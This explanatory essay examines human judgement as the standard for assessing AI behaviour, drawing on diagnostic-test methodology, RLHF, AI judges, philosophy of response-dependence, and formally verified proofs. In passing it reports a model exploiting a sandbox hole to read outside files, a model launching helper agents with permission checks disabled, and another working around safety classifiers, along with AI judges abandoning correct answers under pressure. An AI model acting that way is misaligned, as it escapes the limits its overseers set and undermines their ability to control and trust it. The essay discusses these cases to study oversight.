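# Human judgement as the reference standard for AI behaviour, and its limits

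## Human judgement as the standard for AI behaviour

Human judgement is the usual standard for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves well. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude, learns from text to predict what comes next, but this process does not by itself label one answer as helpful and another as dangerous. People make those judgements when they compare answers, write down principles, inspect the finished model and decide whether to release it. In alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, developers train the model on some of these judgements and use others to check whether the training worked. If people make the same mistake in both sets of judgements, the check will not catch it.

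### Reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. They evaluate a new diagnostic test by giving it to patients alongside the best test already available, which is called the reference standard (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*). They then calculate the new test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. A reference standard is a "gold standard" only if it never errs, and most conditions have no such test, according to Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Researchers sometimes use an expert panel's decision instead.

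An imperfect standard can make a good test look bad. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 infected people and 1,000 healthy ones. The accepted test detects 600 of the infected people and produces no false alarms. The new test is right 95% of the time in both groups, but researchers can only score it against the accepted test, which classifies 1,400 people as healthy, including 400 who are infected. The new test correctly flags 380 of those 400, but the researchers count these as false alarms, along with 50 real ones. Only 970 of the 1,400 results are therefore scored as correct, and the researchers report a specificity of 69% instead of 95%.

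The same thing seems to happen with real patients. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 people in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection that doctors confirm by growing the bacteria in culture. Using a statistical model that allowed for missed infections, they estimated that culture detects only about 60% of cases. Their estimate of one blood test's specificity rose from 73% to 98% when they stopped treating culture as infallible. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, found a similar gap for a DNA test. Its pooled specificity was 1.00 in studies that based the diagnosis on several kinds of evidence, and 0.62 in studies that relied on culture alone.

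A score against a reference standard measures only agreement with that standard. Whether agreement is enough depends on what the developers claim. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers AI systems that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth, which researchers often score against experts' readings of the same X-ray. If the developers claim only that their system marks the dark patches an expert would mark, the paper treats the experts as an adequate standard. If they claim that it detects disease, agreement with the experts doesn't establish that. Dentists can at least check for disease in a tissue sample, but there is no equivalent physical test for whether an AI's response is helpful.

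### Where people's verdicts enter

Many human judgements go into a single AI system, as Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's training, tests and risks, begins with the training data: text from the public internet, other datasets and material that other models generated. Anthropic filtered this data partly with classifiers (programs that sort text into kinds), but somebody had to decide which kinds to keep.

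Anthropic also engages crowd workers for what it calls preference selection: a worker reads two answers and picks the better one. The standard way to train on such picks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate program that takes an answer and returns a score. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person picks A is

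1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a crowd worker picks the first is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores until these predictions match the real picks as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person needs to read the new answers. Because the reward model learned from the crowd workers' picks, any faults in those picks carry over to its scores for text the workers never saw.

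Human judgement can also enter through written principles. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) describes constitutional AI, a technique in which a language model compares answers using such a document as a guide, and a reward model learns to imitate its verdicts. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that the person or program making the comparisons has to interpret the principles each time, because "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" do not settle which should give way in a borderline case.

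An AI judge is a language model that scores or ranks another system's outputs. Developers use AI judges because they are cheap and fast, but the judges have known biases. *PromptOps* (2026) lists sensitivity to the order of the answers, a preference for long and fluent answers, and a preference for text from the judge's own model family. Developers usually address such biases by calibrating the judge against people. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a project on AI facilitators for group discussions, researchers asked 20 people to vote on what the facilitator should have done at 50 moments. The AI judge at first agreed poorly with the people, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers trained the facilitator on the judge's scores anyway, it learned to intervene every fixed number of turns, a rule none of the 20 people had endorsed. After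 the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, its agreement with the majority rose to 0.70. The judge then matched an individual's vote 66% of the time, while two people matched each other only 47% of the time. This is a good result on a small sample, but it also shows how inconsistent the human judgements used as the standard were.

Anthropic then audits the model. Much of the audit is automated, but people still decide what the findings mean. An outside testing partner saw the model exploit a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, which is a human judgement about what the model did. Outside evaluators' findings also inform the decision to launch.

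People continue to judge the model's behaviour after release. One Anthropic product uses the model to scan code for security holes and suggests repairs for a person to review. Such checks help only when the system waits for them. While monitoring its own use of the model, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled.

### Defining, detecting and licensing

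Human judgements of AI behaviour serve different purposes, which are easy to confuse. Sometimes a judgement defines what counts as a flaw. For example, the user's considered view is a large part of what determines whether a reply respects what the user wanted. *Human AI complementarity*, a post on human oversight of AI, calls people "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions of human values.

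At other times a judgement only detects a flaw that exists whether or not anyone sees it. An arithmetic error in a bridge design, for example, is there before the inspector arrives. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) frames much of its research on human supervision this way. The working assumption of its *Cognitive Science* agenda is that an AI's output has a real quality that someone could in theory know, even if the person rating it can't tell.

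Human judgement can also be the basis for deciding whether to deploy a system, and that decision need not depend on flaws. Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its capabilities had increased greatly, and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work. A decision to deploy may rest on reasons to think a system is sound, or only on a search that found no problems.

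A person can have full authority to define the standard for AI behaviour and still be bad at detecting when it isn't met. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to do ordinary RLHF work: read two AI answers, pick the better one, and explain why. On one trial in five, the page asking for the explanation showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, even though nobody was better placed to say which answer they preferred. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rival answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

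The experiment may also undermine the defining role of human judgement, because people who will defend either answer may have had no preference to report. Wu leans towards this view and describes preferences as partly constructed when people are asked about them. But some participants who never flagged a swap still wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, so part of their first judgement had survived. The safer reading is that people have authority over what they want, but a single click is a rather poor record of it.

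Many AI judges are harder than people to mislead about which answer they chose, but they tend to give in when pressed to change it. Wu tried the trick on fifteen language models, calmly telling each one that it had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, far less often than people did. But when Wu stated their choice correctly and pressed them to abandon it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

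### The argument that alignment is a human problem

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this dependence. People are delegating consequential work to AI systems that act fast, at scale and opaquely. The systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, and they are not subject to the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to a person. Safe delegation to AI therefore depends on supervision. Human judgements enter at every stage of supervision, from curating data to overseeing deployed systems, but researchers have barely examined the psychology of those judgements. They conclude that alignment is largely a human problem, and that the central task is to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more than people can watch and do work that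 people cannot understand unaided.

The word "largely" is debatable. If human verdicts enter at every stage, bad ones can spoil any stage, but it doesn't follow that good ones would be enough. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, itself cites the finding that training a model on examples of insecure code can make it misbehave in a wide variety of settings. A rater who spotted every security hole in that code might still not have predicted this. The finding seems to be more about how models generalise than about people. It seems right that somebody has to notice the misbehaviour, and recognise it as misbehaviour, before anyone can fix it, but this shows only that human judgement is necessary, not that it is most of the problem.

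One of the argument's five bottlenecks in human supervision is biased and context-sensitive judgement. Wu recounts a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. They gave other reasons for their choices, and none mentioned position. A crowd worker with the same bias would pass it on to the reward model while sincerely explaining the choice in other terms. Shuffling the answers cancels this particular bias, but somebody first had to know to look for it.

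People also hold different and conflicting values, which RLHF has trouble representing. Suppose 60 of 100 raters firmly prefer a blunt answer and 40 firmly prefer a gentle one. The reward model learns to score the blunt answer about 0.4 points higher, because that gap predicts a 60% chance that a rater will choose it. It would learn the same gap if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent, each with a 60% chance of choosing the blunt answer. Training then pushes towards bluntness for everyone. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes the general result as a single training signal with no trace of who held which view, or why.

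Human reviewers also have limited attention and throughput. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A person reading those outputs at random would read more than 10,000, on average, before finding one. At a minute each, that would take over four working weeks, nearly all of it spent on acceptable outputs, and AISI points out that it is hard to sustain attention on such a stream.

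People are also not good at counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened under different circumstances. A supervisor often needs to do this to judge an action properly. In the sandbox incident, for example, how worried anyone should be depends partly on what the model would have done if the same hole had led to passwords or to another company's records. The log records only what the model did, so the supervisor has to imagine the alternatives.

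The remaining bottleneck is expertise, because supervisors cannot verify work they do not understand. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Someone can at least run that code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such test, that its criteria for success are unclear, and that people's judgements of it err systematically. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise such work. Without them, training on people's verdicts produces a model whose work people approve of, but on these tasks their approval is not evidence that the work is correct.

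## The difference between unintuitive and flawed behaviour

Behaviour is unintuitive if some group of people would not have expected it, and flawed if it departs from what somebody wanted. The common complaint that AI systems fail in unintuitive ways conflates the two. They often coincide, so surprise can help a reviewer find flaws, but either can occur without the other.

Calling behaviour "unintuitive" means little without specifying to whom and when, as a move in the board game Go shows. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever play, and the commentators wondered at first whether it was a mistake. Part of AlphaGo had been trained on records of human games to predict strong players' moves, and it gave a probability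 of about one in 10,000 that a person would choose this one. A beginner would have noticed nothing odd, because beginners have no firm idea of where the 37th stone should go. Professionals have since spent years studying how computers play, and the move would probably startle them less today.

### Response-dependent concepts

Philosophers call concepts of roughly this kind response-dependent. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. In a later version of Johnston's account, a property F is response-dependent if the following holds necessarily, and people can know it without investigating the world:

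x is F if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

For "red", R is the experience of something looking red, S is people with normal sight and C is good light. Philip Pettit's version says less about what redness is. The concept picks out whichever property causes red sensations in normal observers, and science can identify that property. Crispin Wright uses judgements instead of sensations and specifies the conditions in more detail. The surface should be in full view and fairly still, in the light of a cloudy summer noon, and the observer should be attentive and know what the colour word means.

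"Unintuitive" fits the same scheme. Behaviour is unintuitive to a group at a given time if members who understood the situation, but did not yet know the outcome, would have thought the behaviour unlikely. With "red", by contrast, nobody normally asks "to whom?", because the word's meaning already includes a standard observer. *Response-Dependence Theories*, an encyclopedia article, notes that one can even hold that "red" refers rigidly to a property of the actual world. On that view, tomatoes would still be red if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow. The meaning of "unintuitive" is not fixed in this way. A behaviour stops being unintuitive to a group once the group learns to expect it, even if the behaviour itself has not changed.

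"Funny" is a closer match, since how funny a joke is depends on the audience and how often they have heard it. But people do argue about whether a joke that got a laugh was really funny, whereas it would be strange to tell astonished Go professionals that the move wasn't really unexpected to them.

It is harder to say whether "flawed" works this way. Wright approaches such questions through Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and only those. Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. Suppose that careful reviewers objected to all flawed AI behaviour and to nothing else. Socrates's answer seems right for mistakes like the arithmetic error in the bridge design, since the reviewers object because the sum is wrong. Euthyphro's answer looks better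 for a condescending reply, because it is hard to see what condescension could be apart from how people take it.

Some philosophers extend the treatment to morality. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) sets out a simple account on which an act is wrong if it is disposed to produce disapproval in specified beings under specified conditions. Defining "flawed" this way would blur the difference between defining a flaw and detecting one. What somebody wanted may well depend on human responses, but whether the behaviour departs from what they wanted usually doesn't. So behaviour can be flawed even if no reviewer would ever notice, but it can't be unintuitive unless it would surprise somebody.

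Wright also discusses a problem for any definition in terms of ideal inspection. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Anyone who wants to judge its colour properly has to turn on the light, which makes it turn green. The chameleon was red in the dark, even though it would not have looked red under good conditions. An AI system that behaved better whenever it found signs of a test would raise the same problem for a definition of "flawed" as "what careful reviewers would object to under good conditions".

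### Four combinations

AI behaviour can be surprising or not, and flawed or not, which gives four cases. Whether behaviour counts as surprising depends on who is watching. Here, the observers are Go professionals and mathematicians for the surprising but sound cases, and ordinary users or viewers for the rest.

| | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explains what an ABAB rhyme scheme is | Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, names a plausible but wrong position for a player in a football puzzle |
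| **Unexpected** | AlphaGo's move 37; the proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | An image classifier mislabels a photograph after a change that people cannot see |

AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire move 37, but a win is only moderate evidence that a particular move was good. The matrix multiplication result is a clearer example because it comes with a proof.

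A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is, roughly, the smallest power of n that any method can achieve. It cannot be less than 2, because any method must compute all n² entries of the answer. For matrices with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 3 means a billion operations and an exponent of 2 means a million. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4, which means about 5.6 million operations for matrices of that size.

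Many specialists, though not all, had expected the exponent to be 2. *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* (Alman and Li, 2026), written before the proof, calls this a frequent conjecture. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), Chris Umans of Caltech hoped for 2 "because it's beautiful", while Volker Strassen, who found the first method faster than the textbook one, firmly denied that anyone would reach it. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number itself than by anyone being able to prove a value above 2. So the work was unintuitive to different experts in different respects, and perhaps not very unintuitive to Strassen. Its soundness doesn't depend on what they expected. OpenAI wrote a formal version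 of the proof of the exponent for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument.

Adversarial images belong in the unexpected and flawed cell. For example, someone slightly changes the pixels of a dog photograph that a classifier labels correctly, until the classifier labels it a cat. People still see the same dog. The usual definition of an adversarial image thus refers to people twice, since they must not notice the change and the new label must be wrong by the standard of what they see.

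Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when small changes to an image fool a classifier, it is often responding to patterns that really do predict the right label, not to meaningless noise. Ordinary photographs contain these patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features, but people cannot make sense of them and small changes can flip them. In one experiment, the researchers altered images so that a classifier would call the dogs cats, labelled the altered images "cat", and did the same across other categories. They then trained a new classifier on these images. To a person almost every label was wrong, yet the new classifier recognised many ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something true about cats from pictures that looked like dogs.

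*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes results like this to show that the patterns are useful for prediction, and suggests that people may miss them because human perception isn't sharp enough. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image, and did much better than chance for most of the images. So a label that baffles people when they are asked what the picture shows can be fairly predictable when they are asked what a machine would call it. The explanation of adversarial images is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them instead to superposition, in which a neural network packs more features into its neurons than it can keep apart.

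If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the mislabelled dog still seems to be a flaw, but only because people wanted a classifier that relies on what they can see. They wanted this partly because anyone able to change the patterns people can't see could otherwise control the label of an innocent-looking picture. A developer who cared only about accuracy on unaltered photographs would have less reason to complain. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar point when they attribute the problem to a mismatch between the structure of the data and a notion of robustness that people specified.

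### Wrong answers that look right

Anyone who looks at the mislabelled dog can see the mistake, but people can't rely on surprise to catch a wrong result they were expecting. In September 2026 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun posted a paper claiming that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2. This contradicts OpenAI's result, which Lean has checked, so Sun's argument must contain a mistake. Specialists would examine any proof of a famous conjecture closely, but the answer alone would not have made them suspicious. Few people examine a chatbot's replies that closely, relying instead on a general sense of what the model is good at.

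Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people arrive at that sense. They use the term "human generalisation function" for how a person predicts other answers after seeing one. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey drew its questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and produced 18,972 before-and-after comparisons. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. BERT did this fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, so people's generalisations must follow regular patterns. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a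 right one.

Those patterns can mislead people. After seeing Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly, participants became more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic whose answer is −3, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked one football player through a series of position swaps, then gave the wrong position for another player in a nearly identical puzzle. A user who hadn't worked through the swaps would have had no reason to be surprised, because the wrong answer, like the right one, was the name of a position.

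A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user sees the second model solve some multivariable calculus problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong and scores 200 out of 300.

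To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared eight of them with people's estimated confidence. Each answer earned a score of

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the confidence a person would have had in it, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came second to none at 0.392.

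That reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the gap is only 0.013, the researchers estimated it from 500 pairs of questions, and the confidence figures are BERT's predictions of what people would think. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people would have had about 62% confidence, on average, in GPT-4's wrong answers, compared with about 61% in Alpaca's. People were hardly any better at predicting the strong model's failures than the weak one's. All eight models are long out of date, and a current one would be unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong, but people still have to guess where it will fail from the few answers they have seen.

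Exams rely on the same kind of guess. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that an exam can test people on only a tiny part of its subject and still work, because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

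Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let f\* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in F_h, and who answers them all correctly, must have f\*. This guarantee holds only for interpretations in F_h, so a language model might answer every keystone question correctly and still have an interpretation that no person would have. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly all façade.

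"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified ready-made examples a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

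In another test, models graded their own work. Claude 3.5 correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered "third cousins", which is right, but rejected that answer when grading. Mancoridis and colleagues count such a mismatch as a failure of understanding, whether the mistake is in the answer or in the grading. Across nine models, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time.

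The study's weak point is that it doesn't report giving people the same tasks. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. But some students can recite a definition and not use it, which is one reason exams include problems. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by requiring a correct definition and several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding. Even with this stricter requirement, performance on further questions improved only modestly. The error rates come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Whatever the current rates are, an exam designed around human mistakes can miss mistakes that people don't make.

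### What surprise is evidence of

A reviewer's surprise is still useful evidence that an output may be flawed. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, and reviewers are surprised by 60 of the flawed outputs and 90 of the sound ones. Of the 150 surprising outputs, 40% are flawed, compared with 10% of all outputs, so a surprised reviewer has good reason to look more closely. Only about 5% of the 850 unsurprising outputs are flawed, but reviewers who checked only the surprising ones would miss those 40 flawed outputs.

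How much a reviewer can learn from surprise depends on how often flawed outputs surprise the reviewer relative to how often sound ones do. With rates of 60% and 10%, surprise multiplies the odds of a flaw by six. This ratio can change when the system changes, even if the reviewer is as careful as before. A Go program that plays better than its commentators will surprise them more often with good moves. Flawed outputs will surprise reviewers less often if a model's mistakes read like normal answers, or if its code runs without errors but computes the wrong thing. If both rates were 10%, whether an output surprised the reviewer would give no information about whether it was flawed.

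People also have to read and understand an output before it can surprise them. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), following a report in New Scientist, describes a second major result in the abstract of OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper. The model proved that when Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, check whether all the items in a list are different, the number of steps they need grows faster than the list. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound of that kind since the early 1970s, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University thinks it may matter more than the result in the paper's title. OpenAI published it without noticing, so it surprised nobody until outside researchers spotted it.

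## Whether every check ends in human judgement

However many programs check an AI system, a short argument suggests that the checking always comes back to people:

1. To call behaviour flawed is to say that it departs from a standard.
2. Any written standard, such as a benchmark, a specification, a constitution or a reward model, can itself be wrong.
3. People discover that a standard is wrong only when someone judges that it misses what people wanted.
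4. So the chain of checks ends in human judgement.

The argument that every check ends in human judgement is a regress argument, because each check seems to need another to confirm it. Suppose an automatic test rejects a program that an AI wrote, and the developer suspects that the test is wrong. The developer can compare the test with the specification, and the specification with the client's contract. If the contract looks odd, somebody has to ask what the client wanted.

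On a strong reading of the conclusion, human judgement makes a standard correct, so a standard that everyone endorsed on reflection could not be wrong. On a weak reading, judgement is only how people find out whether a standard is correct, and everyone could be mistaken. The argument supports the weak reading much better than the strong one.

### Outcomes as the judge

The premise that flaws are departures from a standard applies to physical failures too. A bridge can collapse whatever anyone thinks of it, but whether the collapse is a failure depends on what the bridge was for. Collapse is normally a failure because people build bridges to get across rivers, but a film crew that builds a bridge in order to blow it up has a problem if it stays standing.

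Even if every check ends in human judgement, some judgements are much easier than others. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Chisholm (1982) quotes in *The Problem of the Criterion*, described a traveller who follows a wrong road without suspecting anything until it ends in a coal pit, when "it requires no great judgment to know that he hath gone wrong". The traveller's destination still matters, because the pit is a mistake only if he meant to go somewhere else. But recognising the mistake at the pit is easier than judging which road to take. This difference matters when reviewers are unreliable, because it is much safer for a chain of checks to end with someone seeing that a bridge has fallen into the river than with a reviewer's opinion that its design looks fine.

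Outcomes can't settle everything, though. Some faults show up only once they have caused harm, so waiting for outcomes is a poor way to test a system that could do serious harm. Other faults never show up at all. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot and recovers anyway may never learn that the advice was bad.

### Formal proof and what people meant

Mathematics seems the most likely field to have a standard that cannot be wrong. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, equals zero only on one line in the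 plane of complex numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read in full.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that it is circular for one computer to check another's work. Part of the answer is that programmers have written Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, in several different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers that passed the proof have also been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. So nobody needs to verify the steps by hand, and a person who tried would be far less reliable than the kernel.

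Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. The first of the Lean community's four criteria for trusting the result is that the statement is correct, and the community relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had carefully vetted it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, but they compared one piece of code with another and did not check whether the code matched what mathematicians meant.

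The vetting mattered because the statement could easily have been wrong. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires a function to return a value for every input. If Lean's filler value at 1 had been zero, the first formal version of the hypothesis would have been false for a reason of no mathematical interest. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people noticed this risk and a proof then showed that the value is not zero.

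Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a simpler example in which the formal statement is wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Someone could write this in Lean using "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The formal statement would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed and reject only attempts to prove it.

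A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement alone needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the rarest groups. The post argues that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

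This complicates the argument, because the evidence came from a proof and not from a person's reading. The proof counts as evidence because mathematicians already believed the classification, and a garbled version of the list would most likely be false and so impossible to prove. But someone has to judge which garbled versions are likely, and some mistakes make a statement easier to prove. An earlier version of one problem in CombiBench, a set of formal mathematics problems, had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with the mathematics.

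"Checked in Lean" can also mean less than a reader assumes. Xena counts 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

### Machines that find the mistakes

The premise that it takes people to judge a standard wrong is the easiest to attack, because machines now find many of the mistakes. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over five sets of Lean problems and their variants. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 of them a machine could certify the defect, for example by finding numbers that made a supposed theorem false.

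One problem that the researchers describe was wrong before anyone translated it into Lean. It gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. Whoever wrote the problem had swapped x and u in the formula. The correct left side is u + x√3, which gives x = 1 and y = 4 for n = 1, and both sides of the equation then equal 16.

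A computer can establish that 28 is not 40 without human help. But the false formula is a defect only because models are supposed to prove the formulas in this benchmark. A benchmark for spotting false claims might include it deliberately. As with the bridge, people supply the purpose, which here is too obvious for anyone to dispute.

Other mismatches are harder to certify. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that automatically translated published theorems into Lean. At first, a translation counted as successful if the file compiled. All five files in the first run were empty, and they passed because an empty file compiles without errors. The researchers then required some content, but each new check let through another kind of failure, such as a correct definition with no theorem attached or a file with only half of the theorem. They concluded that human auditing is "irreducible",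 because no test of the code's form can decide whether it means the same as the published theorem.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The failures show that a test has to take account of meaning, but not that only a person can do so. An AI system that compares the English with the Lean might manage it.

AI systems have done something very close to this. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model writes its own specification from the English and gets credit only if it proves the two specifications equivalent. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on the benchmark. On a first attempt, the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 147 specifications that it later judged defensible readings of the English, but only 59 got credit. In most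 of the other cases, it attributed the failure to the human reference. The full audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

The agents found the errors, and the creators accepted the findings. A reference that contradicted the problem's own description or examples was wrong whether or not its creators agreed. Their acceptance gives everyone else a good reason to believe the audit, which is all that the weak reading requires.

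In 13 further problems, the agents' specification and the reference followed different but defensible interpretations of the English description. If the description doesn't settle which one its author meant, even a better reader can't tell, so someone has to ask the author. An author who never considered the question has to decide. The strong reading is more plausible here, because that decision would make one interpretation correct.

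### How people establish that an AI judge is better

An AI judge may also be better than people at rating ordinary behaviour, where no proof or counterexample is available. But such judges are usually validated by comparing their ratings with people's, which shows only how closely the two agree. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how models behave under pressure, had 50 people rate 50 scenarios and found a strong correlation, 0.84, between their scores and those of its AI judge, although the people and the judge often cited different reasons for similar verdicts. Suppose a panel answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI judge answers 95% correctly, with unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 77% of the questions. A second AI judge that copied the panel's answers, mistakes included, would agree with it on all of them and so be rated higher than the first, despite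 being less accurate.

Comparing AI judges with each other doesn't show which one is right when they disagree. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes this point and sets up a human reference standard instead. Two people labelled 120 recorded tasks without seeing any program's verdict. They found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with a policy, even though both read the same policy document.

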